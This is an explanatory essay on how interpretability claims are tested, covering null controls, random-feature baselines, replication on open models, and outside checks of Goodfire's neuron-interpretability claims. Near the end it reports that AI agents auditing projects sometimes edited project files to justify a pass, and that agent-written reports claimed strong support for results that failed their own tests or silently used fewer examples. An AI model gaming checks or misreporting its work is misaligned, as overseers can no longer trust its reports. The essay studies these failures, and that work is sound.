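The sister project gives some reason for caution about such explanations. With an older, smaller protein model, the estimated disruptions alone predicted disease with an AUROC of only 0.669, while a standard score that needed no training got 0.873. Some of the probes also added little new information. One identified the active sites of proteins with an AUROC of 0.945, but a classifier given only the identity of the amino acid got 0.919. If Evo 2's probes behave similarly, an explanation may describe real changes without giving the reason for the prediction.

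Basic information is also a weak baseline for evaluating the written explanations. A geneticist without Goodfire's system could give the same language model the variant's SpliceAI, AlphaMissense and CADD scores, which are already in the table Goodfire released.

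## Tests against random models and chance

A method can outperform all its rivals and still be misleading if it would have produced an equally convincing explanation of a model that had learned nothing. Readers can't detect this from the explanation alone, but researchers can test for it with a null control, in which they randomise the model's weights, the labels or the choice of features.

### The salmon in the scanner

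In 2009 neuroscientists presented a study in which they had put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, shown it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). A common form of analysis found active spots in the salmon's brain.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues attributed the apparent activity in a dead salmon to the number of statistical tests. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks, and the software tests each one separately. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a scan of a brain with no activity will produce about 130 false alarms. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each block as the number of blocks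 increases. With that correction, the salmon's active spots disappeared.

People often cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. *Go Figure* attributes this partly to the study's only image, which shows the results before the correction. The study made a narrower point that neuroscientists needed to hear. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 brain-scan studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

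*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, SAEs, saliency maps and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

The comparison with the salmon isn't exact, because the salmon's brain held no information about the photographs and its active spots were noise. A random network does hold information about its input, as in the example of the false statements, and the mistake is to credit that information to training. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one will correct this mistake, but a stricter statistical threshold won't.

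### Saliency maps

The modern use of these controls in interpretability dates from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), written by a team mostly at Google. The team replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images.

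Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the answer, changed substantially under both tests. So did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. But maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the team randomised every weight. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a neural network.

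With integrated gradients, another popular method, the map of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of layers had become random. But the signs, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were unrelated to the original ones. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method could fail because of the images chosen for the test. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on a blank background, a good map of a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may do so too. They designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an unrelated object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object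 from the first group. Guided BackProp passed on this task because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones.

This is a good defence of Guided BackProp as a method, but not of the maps that failed. A map of a single digit that looks the same with random weights is no evidence about what the trained network does, even if the method works well on pictures of espressos. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that passing the test is weak evidence. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both pass on the new tasks, so the test can't help choose between them.

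### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who let a language model label an SAE's features often have it grade the labels too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a null control to this procedure. (A transformer is the standard design for language models.) They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

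- the normal trained model
- a copy with random weights throughout
- a copy with random weights but the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens as they enter and leave the model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the feature was active on those tokens. The automatic interpretability score is the AUROC of these decisions.

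On the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained model and the random ones overlapped. The version given noise scored close to 0.5, so the grading procedure wasn't giving everything a high score. Common measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were also often similar for the trained and random models.

This is probably because a random network scrambles the word "Tuesday" in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" is then correct and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve the sparse structure of language and some evidence that they add to it, but did not establish which effect matters more.

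The scores did separate trained from random models in some settings. On the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Anthropic's researchers ran the same control in 2023 on a single-layer model, and the score passed. Their check was sound for that model but couldn't guarantee that the score would be meaningful on larger ones. Another team found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones.

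Heap and colleagues also tried a measure that the automatic score ignores, the variety of tokens on which a feature is active. If *pᵢ* is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *i*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A feature active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy therefore differed between trained and random models in a way the standard score did not show, but high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise version had the highest entropy of all.

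### What a failed control rules out

Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to find real features in trained models. Their result discredits the average score as evidence of real features. If a company reports that its features average 0.85, and a random copy of the model also gets 0.85, the company may still have found a real feature for flattery, because an average over a hundred features can't show whether any particular one is real.

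But the company then needs other evidence for the flattery feature, preferably from a test that a random network's features would fail. It could check whether the feature responds to flattery in many different wordings, or whether removing it makes the model flatter less. If the average score is its only evidence, customers still can't tell whether the feature represents flattery.

A discovery can also survive a failed control if it no longer depends on the method that suggested it. In Goodfire's Alzheimer's work, a copy of the Pleiades model with random weights might well have preserved information about the length of DNA fragments, since length is a property of the input. But the later test of fragment length didn't use Pleiades, so a failed control on the SAE wouldn't change its result.

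### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as something they estimate from data, like the average height of a population. To do so they have to decide which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation *e* is the one with the smallest average error over the questions *q*:

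*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the model's real answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts)

For a probe, the question is which class each input belongs to. The candidate explanations are linear formulas, and the error is the share of inputs misclassified. For a circuit, the candidate explanations are subsets of the model's parts, and the question is how the output changes when the researcher ablates everything outside the subset.

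Several incompatible explanations can have equally small errors. Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, and either one is enough to produce a behaviour. A researcher who ablates everything except A sees the behaviour continue and concludes that A is the circuit. Another researcher does the same with B and concludes that B is the circuit. If the two circuits are the same size, a preference for the smaller one can't decide between them. Ablating only A would show that A isn't solely responsible, because the behaviour would survive. Méloux and colleagues think that many of the field's unreliable results come from questions like this, which the available evidence can't settle. They want researchers to report all the explanations that fit when this happens.

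They also want a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with stated alternatives. In practice the researcher runs the whole method on *B* randomised versions and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random versions matches the real model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Several kinds of null control don't require retraining the model, so limited compute is a poor reason to skip them. The choice of what to randomise matters more than the compute needed, because each choice tests something different.

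| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What it means if the score barely drops |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The model's design and the input | The score doesn't depend on training |
| All the weights except the embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | The later layers add little that the method can detect |
| The labels for a probe | The activations | The procedure has a mistake in it |
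| The choice of features | The model and the intervention | Almost any feature would have the same effect |

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of the model. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words appeared, and words like "dreadful" reveal a reviewer's opinion, so probes can detect sentiment even in a random copy. The later layers of the real model also showed an upward trend.

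With parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names gave the clearest positive result. In a small Pythia model, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones. The gap was small but about 25 times the usual variation among random copies, so the later layers had almost certainly learned some geography. Most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings, though. (The model learned those in training too, but the random copies kept them.)

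Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This exemption allows the informal research that Olah and Jermyn defended, but a company that uses an exploratory result to sell a product is doing more than suggesting a hypothesis.

### One feature against a thousand

A control with random features can be just as revealing. In the example at the beginning, feature 8,113 is labeled "false claims about geography". (All the numbers here are invented.) The model answers 6% of 500 geography questions wrongly without steering, and 24% when the researcher steers with the feature. The standard error of this 18-point increase is about 2.2 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. The feature appears to control whether the model gets geography right.

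She then steers the model with 1,000 randomly chosen features at the same strength and asks the same questions. On average the errors rise by 14 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and 212 of the features raise them by at least 18. So

*p* = (1 + 212) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of the random features do at least as well as hers. A strong push in almost any direction damages the model enough that it gets more geography questions wrong. She might still be able to support her claim by showing that her feature doesn't affect history and arithmetic, while random features harm performance on every subject. But she would have to test the 1,000 random features on history and arithmetic too.

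Suppose instead that her feature had raised the errors by 25 points. Only about 14 of the random features would match that, for a *p* of 0.015, which looks convincing. But if she had tried 50 features and reported the best, the fair comparison is with the best of 50 random features. The chance that at least one of them reaches 25 points is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5

This is the salmon's problem again, and readers can detect it only if she reports how many features she tried.

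Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, ran a test of this kind on two small Gemma 3 models. They looked for SAE features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, altered them one at a time, and did the same with random features that were active on the test questions. The random features had to be active because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a control of inactive features would be far too easy to beat.

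Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the selected features shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the best wrong one more than random features did, and corrected more wrong answers. But the selected features seldom changed the model's answer, and the direction of their effect wasn't stable when the team reordered the options or reworded the prompt. A feature that caused the model's mistakes should have a similar effect whether the options begin with "A." or "(A)". They conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than the mechanism behind the errors.

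They also report that 95.5% of the features used by their adaptation of an earlier method, HalluSAE, were too closely tied to the format or topic of the questions. That figure should be compared with the failure rate expected by chance. The team ranks features on four kinds of dependence, and a feature fails if it lands in the top fifth on any of them. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of all features would fail. HalluSAE's features still look worse than average, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the 95.5% alone.

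### A steering effect that passed the control

A result can beat random features and still be discouraging. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found SAE features that track whether a model recognises an entity, such as a person or film. Steering with these features could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent facts about ones it didn't. A developer might hope to use such features to make the model answer when it knows and decline when it doesn't.

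Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026) tested single features in Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model. The best one separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error. Steering with one feature didn't improve the model's refusals.

Removing 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing 200 random features, which is overwhelming by the usual standards. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were right. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to zero. The other responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. So the model was refusing less often, but it was making up answers.

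The random control showed that the effect was specific to these 200 features, but only checking the answers revealed that it was harmful. Someone who measured only refusals could have reported a success. A model that knows an entity ought to answer more than 8% of questions about it correctly, so the questions may have been very hard or the grading very strict. The fall to zero is therefore less informative than the rise in wrong answers.

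### Five methods and five proteins

Biology is an unusually good place to test explanations because experiments have already found some of the answers. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off, and many of them recognise a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three DNA models to predict where five of these proteins attach. They used five interpretation methods to find the letters behind each prediction, and compared the results with motifs from a public database.

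The methods often disagreed. The average correlation between two methods' rankings of the letters was at most 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was slightly negative for one pair. Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's 20 most important positions. The closest pair had about 13 positions in common. Zhou and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they write that even this pair agreed on fewer than half. Their score for the pair, 0.494, is the number of shared positions divided by the number that either method chose.

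The comparison with known motifs gave stronger evidence against the methods. In results for one of the models, all five methods typically recovered more than half of the motif for CTCF, a protein whose motif is long and distinctive. For MAX, which the team had also chosen as an easy case, the typical overlap was only 20% to 40%. For SP1 and TBP it was close to zero, about the overlap expected from a randomly placed window, since a motif takes up only a small part of the sequence.

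The interpretation methods may not be the only reason the motifs were missed. SP1 binds to regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP to regions rich in A and T. A model could predict both fairly well from the overall mix of letters without learning the motif, and an accurate explanation of that model would then miss the motif too. Zhou and colleagues partly tested this by masking the letters that each method ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP, the model's predictions hardly changed, so the methods hadn't found a small set of letters that the model depended on. If the model was using the overall mix, there may have been no such set to find. Either way, a biologist who took the highlighted letters to be the binding site would be mistaken.

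Researchers could still have picked a few sequences in which the highlighted letters fell exactly on the motif, and published those. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretation methods, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one method. In nearly half they relied on judging the results by eye, and in most they reported one to three successes without saying how many cases they had examined. The resulting recommendations include running the same method on shuffled DNA. Most of these papers presumably came from universities and hospitals with no interpretability product to sell, so commercial incentives can't be the main reason such controls are missing.

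## Replication by outside researchers

Outside researchers can often add a control or baseline that a paper lacks, if the authors have released enough material. They can also check a result by reproducing or replicating it. Reproduction is rerunning the original code on the original data, which catches mistakes as well as choices the authors forgot to mention. Replication is testing the same claim with new code, data or models, which shows whether the result depended on some peculiarity of the first experiment.

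### What an outsider needs

For a full check of an interpretability result, an outsider needs:

- The model's weights, in the exact version the authors used. A chat model and the base model it came from can give different results.
- The code, because a written description nearly always leaves out some choices.
- The data, including any examples the authors discarded and their reasons.
- The prompts, both the ones the model answered and the ones that told an LLM judge how to grade.
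- The thresholds. Goodfire's hallucination monitor flagged claims with an estimated 70% chance or more of being false. At 50% it would have caught more false claims and challenged more true ones.
- The grading rules. In the same project, Gemini accepted a vague "please double-check" as a correct retraction, which a stricter grader might have marked as a failure.

A replication needs only a clear statement of the claim and a suitable model. But if it fails and the original code is unavailable, nobody can tell whether the claim was wrong or the outside researcher built something slightly different.

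Some claims are easy to check. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, studied how models keep track of what other people believe. If a prompt states that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes and "New Jersey" when asked where the final is. When they set one attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) of Pythia-1B to zero, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 0.86 to 0.34. They write that accuracy on questions about facts "remains at 0.71", but their next sentence gives its normal level as 0.78, so it may have dropped a little. Anyone can check these results by downloading Pythia-1B and zeroing the same head.

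### Closed models

Nobody outside Anthropic can replicate an interpretability experiment on Claude itself. Customers of a closed model send text and get text back, so they can check claims about its behaviour but can't read its activations, train a probe on them or ablate any part of the model. Outsiders can at best try the same experiment on an open model.

This is how an outsider followed up Anthropic's work on the J-lens, which Anthropic had demonstrated on a single closed family of models. The technique depends on a simple measurement. A researcher nudges the activations at layer *ℓ* by a small amount Δ*h*, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages over many texts. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer, with

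change in the final layer ≈ *J* × Δ*h*

Because the final layer determines the next word, the matrix shows which words each nudge makes more likely. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured this on open models and asked questions Anthropic had left open, such as when in training the structure forms and whether it transfers from one model to another. The data are public. Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, warns that nearly everything on the page is "vibe coded". Claude Fable helped plan the experiments, ran them with little supervision and drafted the article.

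A study of open models can show that a phenomenon is general, but it can't confirm the original result. If the effect also appears in open models, Anthropic's claim becomes more believable, but the measurements of Claude could still contain an error. If the effect doesn't appear, Anthropic can reply that Claude is different, and it may be right.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Goodfire's best-known result of 2026 is about models that anyone can download, so it is a good test of how outside researchers check results when access isn't an obstacle.

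The result is about neurons, the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer of a transformer. Researchers once hoped to understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts first, and SAEs became popular as a way to do this.

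In October 2026 Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words arguing that the field had misread the evidence. He calls it an informal essay and a "working hypothesis". Cammarata is the Goodfire researcher whose work had interested Altman, as The Information reported.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, all of them broadly interpretable, and put the improved model online for anyone to browse. These models are small enough for a university group to retrain, so replicating this part of the essay should take fairly little compute.

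He also withdraws a piece of evidence that he had helped to produce. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the field took it as a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published a second. People can hold Cammarata's new view or the old one and still find it alarming that researchers relied on a single unreplicated example for about seven years. (Other evidence for superposition exists, particularly from small artificial networks, so losing this circuit doesn't settle the matter.)

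### The 90% estimate

In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though many of these also have minor functions closely related to it. About 7% have two related functions, and the team can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

A neuron pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. In current language models the activation is usually

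*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

where *x* is the input to the block, and *g* and *u* are lists of weights that the neuron learned. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. The first factor therefore works like a gate, and when the gate is open the second factor decides the sign. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the model's activations, where *w* is its output direction, so a negative activation pushes the model the opposite way from a positive one.

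Counting poles makes sense, since the two signs can have different effects, but it gives a higher clean percentage than counting neurons. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in 0.9² = 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may do two unrelated things, one for each sign.

Cammarata qualifies the number in a long note. It depends on how weak an activation one counts, on the layer, and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked only at strong activations in the sets he had studied most closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says those samples were small. He included a figure because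 early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to take it as a "broad pointer".

The note also describes a correction that could bias the estimate. The auditing tool had flagged the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool could not detect because it used only earlier text. Cammarata writes that closer study of such "unrelated jobs" almost always ends this way. Even if that is true, re-examining only the neurons that failed can raise the estimate but not lower it. Some of the neurons that passed might look worse on a second inspection.

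The 90% figure is far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median score was 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since, so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from each. Applying the new audit to one of the old models would help separate their effects.

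The caveats are thorough and unusually candid, but the subtitle is much bolder, with its claim that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters".

### First responses

One researcher called the Goodfire researcher's essay a major moment in the history of science, and another thought it the year's most important AI paper, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

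Three well-known researchers were less enthusiastic. Potts considered it little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

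Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still understand little about how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. All three responses were expert opinions rather than tests, and they addressed an essay whose technical results Goodfire hadn't yet published.

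### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate. Cammarata, one of the paper's five authors, had written that it would include more about models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but all the results in the abstract come from the Qwen model.

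That model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, runs on every token. The experts that the router picks have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. The team kept the 320 (7.8%) with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, the standard measure of its error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%.

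They also grouped the situations in which each neuron matters into "modes", according to the circuits involved. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
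- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations, and recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had done and that a simulation could have repaired.
- Given only the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is impressive because a vague or wrong description would be of little use for it. The 95% is less impressive because the judge only had to tell the text that activates a neuron from random text. Random text seldom has anything to do with Colorado, for example, so a roughly correct description of a Colorado neuron would be enough. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would have been harder to tell apart.

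Tigges and colleagues make weaker claims than the essay. They write that some neurons do have unrelated meanings, and claim only that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions. They report that a "majority" of neurons have one dominant mode, which is weaker than the essay's 90% figure, and they define a mode by circuits rather than by topic, so the paper doesn't confirm that figure. It does include a comparison with random directions, the kind of control critics often ask for.

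Four days later, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) praised the work and asked what was in the texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is meant to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text matters less. The user suggests trying the method on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The user also proposes testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does, a baseline that few interpretability papers include.

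### A test on 23 models

The most substantial outside check so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by a group that posts on LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026). Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons and measured the rise in loss. The group instead allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model then needs on each token. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, of which 17 were dense (every neuron runs on every token) and six were mixtures of experts.

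In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This fits the idea that neurons become more specialised as a network grows. But the largest Gemma has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose:

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

The other families showed the same pattern less dramatically.

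| Family | Sizes (weights) | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share is a reasonable measure of how specialised neurons are, but the number matters more for explaining a single token in full. A person can't read through 286,000 neurons, even if every one has a perfect label. Explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer.

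The group also looked again at the model Goodfire had tested. Goodfire's 7.8% covers only the experts that the router picks, and the team left the shared expert running in full. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The arithmetic fits a shared expert with 512 neurons in each layer:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

That is slightly unfair to Goodfire, since none of those 512 were candidates for removal under the rule. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. So 12% is probably the best single figure to compare with other models, and it's still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma. Tigges and colleagues specified in their abstract that they were ablating "MoE neuron activations" (MoE stands for mixture-of-experts), but many readers will have taken 7.8% as a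 figure for the whole model.

A potentially more serious finding is that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted among experts. Neurons inside experts look very selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But a router that sends mostly punctuation to one expert will make every neuron in that expert look like a punctuation neuron. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and says the result may not carry over.

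This is also an unreviewed post, with a longer paper on the group's own website, and its title claims more than its evidence supports. Cammarata's essay is mainly about what neurons mean, but the outside researchers measured how many neurons a model needs and did not test the 90% estimate. They say a labelling study that tests it is coming, and they invited Goodfire to object. Goodfire hadn't commented under the post by the next day, which is too soon to draw any conclusion from its silence.

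Even so, informal publication worked here as it should. Goodfire described its rule clearly and used an open model, and within three weeks outsiders had applied the same idea to 23 models and found a qualification that Goodfire's readers needed.

### How to test the 90%

Months before the essay, other researchers had reached conclusions broadly in line with Goodfire's. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. inneratom-ai credit this line of work to Transluce. Arora and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and two of them had also worked on AxBench, so they had no obvious reason to favour Goodfire.

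In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) came closer to the question of meaning. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The study isn't fully independent, because Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. The study doesn't test the 90% figure either. A neuron that adds one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would pass their test because it never adds both at once.

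One of their examples shows why the grading rule matters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about John the Evangelist. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron does the same thing in both cases. The Titanic neuron passed on similar grounds. More neurons will pass an audit that requires either the inputs or the outputs to have something in common than one in which the auditors must choose a single criterion in advance.

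In a proper test, getting a rule that different graders apply in the same way is much harder than doing the statistics. With 400 randomly chosen poles and a true share of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, which gives a margin of about three percentage points either way.

Graders may also find connections too easily. Cammarata explains many odd combinations by saying that a neuron grew from one function into a related one. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He has watched neurons grow during training, so he has evidence for this explanation beyond its plausibility. But a grader who sees only the trained neuron might think of a similar explanation for almost any pair of topics.

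A null control would measure this. The researcher could build fake poles by mixing texts from two unrelated neurons, and slip them in among the real ones. Suppose graders say that 40% of the fakes have one job (an invented number), and that they make the same mistake equally often with real poles that have unrelated jobs. If *t* is the true share of clean poles, the graders will report

*t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.4

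A reported 90% would then mean a true share of about 83%. Cammarata's general point would still hold, and might well hold after a bigger correction. But if graders accepted 85% of the fakes, the true share would be only about 33%.

### Rerunning thirty projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects. They used MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a project's report, rerun its code and test its conclusions on new models or data. They built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Scribe, a free Goodfire tool that records what the code does.

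People wrote ten of the 30 projects, and AI agents produced the other 20, ten by repeating published papers and ten by exploring open questions. Over 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility. At most two projects therefore had none, so at least eight of the ten human-written projects had one. 80% of all the projects had at least one failure in coherence, which includes whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

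A failure could be quite minor, however. Many involved missing packages or incompatible software versions, and one item on the checklist was redundant code. The scoring was strict as well. Each evaluation ran three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. To see what this can do, suppose a flawless project faces eight checks, and each run of a check has an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one failure is

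1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The three runs probably share many of their mistakes, which would lower the figure. The 90% is still a poor estimate of how many interpretability findings are wrong.

In one agent-written project, the report said that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit that had scored −4.2% on the project's own test. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts, so the circuit failed the project's own null control. A third report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun got 0.72 because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Using fewer examples made this result look worse, but it could just as easily have made it look better.

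Among the human-written projects, one on removing knowledge from language models didn't include the code for its probes or its tests of resistance to attack. Another, on how models represent the beliefs of characters in stories, included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These problems make the work harder to reproduce, but they don't mean the findings are false.

Human experts went through the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The people missed more in the parts that take longest, such as rerunning code, and they spent 2.2 hours on an average project. The agents missed 20 problems, including one where a report gave a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average effect over all the tasks. If every reported problem was real and the two sides searched independently, a standard estimate of the total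 is

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

where 118 is the number the agents found. That would leave about 15 problems that both sides missed, and more if people and agents tend to overlook the same things.

Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, and each project was checked by only one of them. They also rated the quality of their own system's evaluations, giving it more than 4.7 out of 5. Outside judges might have given lower scores. Bai and colleagues also report that in early runs their agents sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

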